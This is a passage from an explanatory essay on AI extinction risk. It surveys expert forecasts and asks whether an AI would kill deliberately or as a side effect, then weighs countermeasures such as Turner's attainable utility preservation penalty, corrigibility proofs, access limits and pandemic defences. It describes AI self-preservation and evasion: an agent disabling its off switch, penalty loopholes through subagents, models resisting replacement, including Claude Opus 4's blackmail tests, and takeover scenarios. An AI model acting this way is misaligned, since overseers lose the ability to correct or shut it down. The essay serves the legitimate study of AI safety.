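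In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

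Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question they saw.

Groups with a special interest in the subject give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. These people may know more about the arguments than the average machine-learning researcher, but people who already find the arguments convincing are also more likely to attend such events. We can't tell from the surveys which effect is larger.

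Forecasters with good records are far less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. AI specialists put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The specialists also gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which implies that about a quarter of such catastrophes would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply a slightly smaller share, so both groups thought some people would probably survive one.

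In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again about a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some participants thought AI would soon play a part in so many things that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main alternatives to AI were substantial risks in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same nuclear war, and only one of them would blame AI for it. The median participant saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so a low forecast may partly reflect confidence that governments will step in.

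Some individuals state what they assume governments will do when they estimate the risk of extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no timeframe. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These statements received a lot of attention, but none gives separate figures for deliberate and incidental killing.

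The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050, and their answers varied widely. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

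### Catastrophes that kill nobody

"Catastrophe" can cover events much smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

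An event could qualify by killing more than a million people, causing more than $100 billion in losses, or doing intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. We can therefore learn very little from the 21.5% figure about the chance of mass death. We can learn just as little about intent, because the harms that advanced capabilities might cause include misuse, misalignment and other unintended outcomes, as MIT Sloan explains.

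The table shows how many people could still be alive after an event that only just met each definition, starting from a population of 8.2 billion. In the tournament, humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The 95% threshold comes from a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Event | People who could still be alive |
|---|---|
| Extinction in the strict sense | None |
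| Extinction in the 2022 tournament | Just under 5,000 |
| A 95% fall in population | 410 million |
| A 10% fall in population | 7.4 billion |
| Catastrophe in the study of 272 experts | Nearly everyone |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, in the AI Impacts survey | Everyone |

The 10% from AI Impacts is about 26 times the 0.38% from the tournament, partly because the two groups disagree and partly because the AI Impacts question also covers futures in which nobody dies.

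### Counting the risks that people write about

The AI Risk Repository seems to offer a way around these problems. Its creators, led by researchers at MIT, collected 777 risks from 43 existing classifications for their 2024 paper and recorded whether the source presented each harm as intentional. They coded about 35% of the risks as intentional and about the same share as unintentional. For the rest, the source did not make the intent clear. Later versions of the database contain more than 1,600 risks.

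The database counts descriptions of risks, so these figures don't imply an even chance that an AI catastrophe would be deliberate. Ten papers that warn about deepfakes can add ten entries, while a likely route to extinction that only one paper describes adds one. Most of the entries are also about harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation, and the balance between intended and unintended harm could be completely different among harms that kill millions. The figures do show that people who write about AI risk have not concentrated on either kind of harm at the expense of the other.

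### Has anyone asked about intent?

None of the surveys above covered whether an AI would kill people as a means or as a side effect. The closest question, which some included, was how malicious people compare with misaligned machines as a danger. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about the main danger of the next ten years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, malicious use came first with 37.9%, structural effects such as economic disruption and concentrated power followed with 28.2%, and misalignment ranked below both.

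Those percentages represent 39 and 29 people, so the gap between the first two answers could easily be due to chance. "Malicious use" also included disinformation and cyberattacks, which rarely kill anyone.

Larger surveys have found a similar order. In the latest AI Impacts survey, around 70% of researchers thought that dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 11% named malicious use as their greatest worry, 10% named misuse, and 3% named the threat to human existence from an out-of-control AI.

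AI researchers as a whole seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. But we can't infer from their level of concern how likely they think each scenario is, or how many people they think it would kill. A researcher might worry most about terrorists because an attack that killed a thousand people seems quite likely, and still think that only a misaligned AI could kill everyone. The answers also don't specify what a misaligned AI would do. A respondent who chose misalignment might have been imagining an AI that killed on purpose, by poisoning its operators, or as a side effect, by covering the fields with solar panels.

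*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models, rather than people, and asked for the main cause of human extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate of the total risk was 10%. This matches the latest AI Impacts result but does not independently support it, because the models were probably trained on many human estimates. The survey offered four causes, one of which was loss of control over AI, and that answer does not separate deliberate from incidental killing either.

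A survey could describe a takeover in which most people die and ask how likely it is that the AI's plan would have worked just as well if they had lived. Respondents would also need to say whether they were thinking of most of the victims or all of them, since the balance in Greenblatt's figures differs between deaths and extinction.

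## Does the distinction change how to prevent the harm?

Critch and Tsimerman conclude that each of their five kinds of omnicide calls for different preventive measures. They do not propose any, partly because most would involve political choices about how much liberty to trade for security and who should have the power to prevent a catastrophe. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that a similar disagreement, over whether an AI takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%, should make little difference to what people do, because humanity would lose control of its future either way.

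Both views could be right, because they answer different questions. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and asks how much the death toll matters. Critch and Tsimerman ask who would start the killing. In three of their five categories, people would start it, and they could do so without any AI taking over.

Greenblatt's view is convincing for anyone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. Suppose a research programme would reduce the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points. If a takeover would kill 25% of 8.2 billion people, the programme would save about 2 million lives on average. If it would kill 90%, the programme would save about 7.4 million, and it would be worth funding in either case. But the cause of death matters a lot to someone who wants to make a takeover less deadly. Vaccines might save many people if an AI released a virus to seize power, but would save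 nobody if it boiled the oceans.

### A penalty for side effects

An AI that kills people as a side effect does not need their deaths, so its developers might be able to prevent them with a small change to its goal. But nobody can list everything an AI should leave alone. In his thesis, Turner proposed a general penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent earns points for its task but loses some for changing how well it could pursue a range of unrelated goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Turner hoped that an agent that kept its ability to pursue many random goals would also leave most of what people care about intact.

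The agent's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the highest score the agent could get on extra goal i after taking that action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for crossing a room, and could score 10 on each of two extra goals if it did nothing. The direct route permanently pushes a crate into a corner, which lowers one of those scores to 4, a change of 6 out of 20, or 0.3. If the penalty for this change is weighted by λ = 0.67, Turner's usual value, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8. Walking around the crate barely changes either score, so it is worth almost 1, and the robot takes the detour.

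Turner tested the penalty in five small grid worlds, one of which had a crate like this. He gave the agent 30 randomly generated extra goals, although about five were enough in the crate world. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five worlds, while an agent with the full version of the penalty avoided it in all five.

Simpler versions of the penalty failed in a world where an off switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two turns. Suppose the agent's only extra goal gives it a point for every turn it stays on, and each point is worth 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. By Turner's calculation, an agent that does nothing this turn can still get 249 by disabling the switch next turn. The penalty for disabling it now is only 0.67 × 1/249 ≈ 0.003, so the agent disables it.

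The full version instead compares what would happen if the agent acted and then waited for several turns. Staying on is worth 250 and being off is worth nothing, so the agent now loses about 0.67 points for disabling the switch. Reaching the goal ends the game and the extra goals with it, so the agent loses another 0.67. It would lose about 1.34 points to gain 1, so it accepts shutdown. The penalty could therefore also reduce killing as a means, since an AI that accepts shutdown has no reason to poison the engineers at the switch.

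### How the penalty can fail

The penalty worked less consistently in SafeLife, a much more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow and die. On one task, the penalised agent did 28% as much damage as an ordinary agent. On another it did about 75% as much, and on a third it did 63% as much but scored worse on the task. When Turner set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

Turner suggests starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reply that the range of useful penalties may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. They also object that doing nothing is not always safe. A driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and an AI that stopped running a country's electricity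 supply could kill people in hospitals.

The penalty also depends on what counts as doing nothing. When Turner, in one version of the penalty, compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. An AI doctor with the same penalty might have reason to undo its cures. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves this problem, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it removes the incentive to clean up accidental damage.

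The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI loses points for every kilogram of waste. The AI might choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Carefully chosen extra goals could correct this, but developers would then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

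AUP's most serious flaw as a way to prevent mass death is that it protects the agent's own options but not other people's, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. An AI that covered the farmland with solar panels would kill the farmers but keep many of its own options, since it might be able to remove the panels later and grow wheat again. The paper proposes ruling out harm to people first and letting the AI pursue its own goal only within that limit.

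*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes another loophole. The penalty measures what the agent itself could do later, so an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own abilities while another agent it has built remains free to act. A more intelligent agent would probably find more such loopholes, so AUP would be least reliable for the systems most able to kill everyone.

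### Does it work for language models?

Nobody can calculate how well a language model could later achieve every possible goal, so *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. Their method penalises actions that score very differently from a cautious alternative. In a text adventure game, one setting cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. The penalty becomes heavier after a violation and lighter after good behaviour, but nobody could adjust it after an extinction. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this approach is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

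Other researchers penalise particular actions. In *RLVP* (2026), agents lost points during training for breaking rules, such as one against repeating a request that someone had just refused. That rule might have helped with OpenAI's agent that kept asking a government website for hospital data. On one benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without it. Unlike AUP, which was meant to cover unforeseen dangers, rules like these help with dangers that developers have already thought of.

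Current safeguards against side effects are similarly specific. For example, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes software that gives an agent only the permissions it needs, or blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. These measures are designed to prevent small-scale harms such as deleted files, rather than disasters such as famines.

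### Removing the reason to strike first

People can make an AI less likely to kill as a means by giving it less to fear from them or less interest in resisting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes the second approach. It ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by a version of AUP) and doing the task. They are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays small if the AI learns all five objectives accurately. Developers would still have to find out whether it had, which is the hardest part of the problem when a system might be hiding its goals.

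Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts takes the first approach. Anthropic has already taken a smaller step in that direction. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

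This promise costs little and could help with an AI that mainly wants to avoid deletion. It offers nothing to an AI that wants paperclips, because a stored copy doesn't make any. An AI might also not believe the promise, as Claude Opus 4 did not trust the promise of a like-minded successor in the blackmail experiments. Even better terms would do little to restrain an AI that was certain to win, and nothing to restrain one that wanted people dead.

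### Keeping weapons out of people's hands

Limits on access are most useful against individuals and small groups, who need other people's models, materials and equipment. Several AI developers already filter dangerous biology questions. In October 2024 the British government published guidance asking companies that make DNA to order to check both the sequence and the customer. The guidance is voluntary, so even if most suppliers followed it, a terrorist could still order from one that didn't. Checks on DNA orders could also slow down an AI that needed a laboratory's help.

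They would do little to stop a government, which can build its own models and laboratories. Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches are more relevant to states, though they cover only the final decision.

Defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, work equally well whether the pathogen came from the terrorists, the desperate company, a rogue AI or a laboratory accident. For pathogens, Critch and Tsimerman's categories are therefore more useful for preventing an attack than for surviving one. Greenblatt likewise thinks some measures could reduce deaths from pandemics that rogue AIs start, even without preventing an eventual takeover.

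The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. Suppose 100 people have a new virus when scientists identify it, and the number doubles every ten days. About 100,000 people would have caught it by day 100, and everyone on Earth by about day 260 if nothing slowed it down. Factories would still need time to make billions of doses, so masks and clean indoor air would matter at least as much as vaccines at first. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once.

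### Keeping people necessary

Neither vaccines nor access limits would help if people lost their land and income through thousands of legal transactions. An impact penalty would not help much either. If 10,000 electricity companies each had an AI that took 0.01% of the farmland, together the AIs would take all of it, but each one would change very little compared with doing nothing.

One response to gradual disempowerment is to require humans in certain jobs, such as judge, soldier or company director. But a legal requirement doesn't make people necessary in practice. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, AIs cannot stand for election at first, so human politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. In their story of killing by AI, employees likewise carry out AGIs' instructions.

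Governments could instead guarantee people a share of what machines produce. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People who depend on such a payment need enough political power to defend it, and defending it would be harder if they had also lost their jobs.

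Another option is to reserve the resources themselves. In 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on farmland, with exceptions for designs that leave room for crops. This kind of ban directly addresses the problem in Critch and Tsimerman's story, though Italy's had nothing to do with AI, because nobody can outbid a farmer for land to use in a way the law forbids. Such a ban would last only as long as voters and courts could enforce it.

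Measures against one cause can make another worse. In the same year, Utah forbade its government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. If every government did the same, robots could not become the property owners and voters who outnumber humans in the story. But Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite to prevent a war. An AI that could own property would have less reason to fight for it, but more money to buy farmland. A compromise might allow AIs to own computers and make contracts but not to vote or buy land.

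### Which measures help with several causes?

The table compares the main options, assuming that people actually manage to carry them out.

| Measure | AI kills as a side effect | AI kills as a means | People use AI to kill | Structural pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | Yes, if the AI finds no loophole | Partly | No, attackers would remove them | Very little |
| Better terms for AIs | No | Partly | No | Could make it worse |
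| Limits on access | No | Partly | Yes, except against states | No |
| Pandemic defences | Only against accidental releases | Partly | Yes, against pathogens | No |
| Reserved land and income | Only while people can enforce it | No | No | Yes |
| Not building AI able to take over | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

Not building systems able to take over would have the broadest effect. It would prevent any single AI from overheating the planet against people's wishes, exterminating its opponents or hunting down survivors out of hostility. It would also deny terrorists and governments the most powerful weapon available. But a weaker system could still help someone make a virus, and millions of narrower systems could still take people's jobs and land. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on takeover is sound for the causes of death that involve a takeover, but Critch and Tsimerman are right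 that the other causes need separate measures.

Food reserves and manual controls would also help prevent harm from several causes, because people who could live without AI for a few months could switch it off more easily. Switzerland already requires importers to keep several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and medicines. Such reserves would make little difference against an AI that nobody could switch off.

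Some existing laws cover several causes at once. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It covers models that give expert help with biological and similar weapons, models that evade their developers' control, and models that, without supervision, do something that would be murder if a human did it.

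The reference to murder makes intent relevant again. In California, a killing can be murder if the killer consciously disregarded a danger to life, even if he didn't want anyone to die. An AI that knowingly starved people to build solar farms might therefore meet the definition, while one whose new coolant unexpectedly destroyed the crops probably would not. This part of the law depends more on what the AI foresaw than on whether it needed the deaths. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not prohibit them from building a system that could take over.
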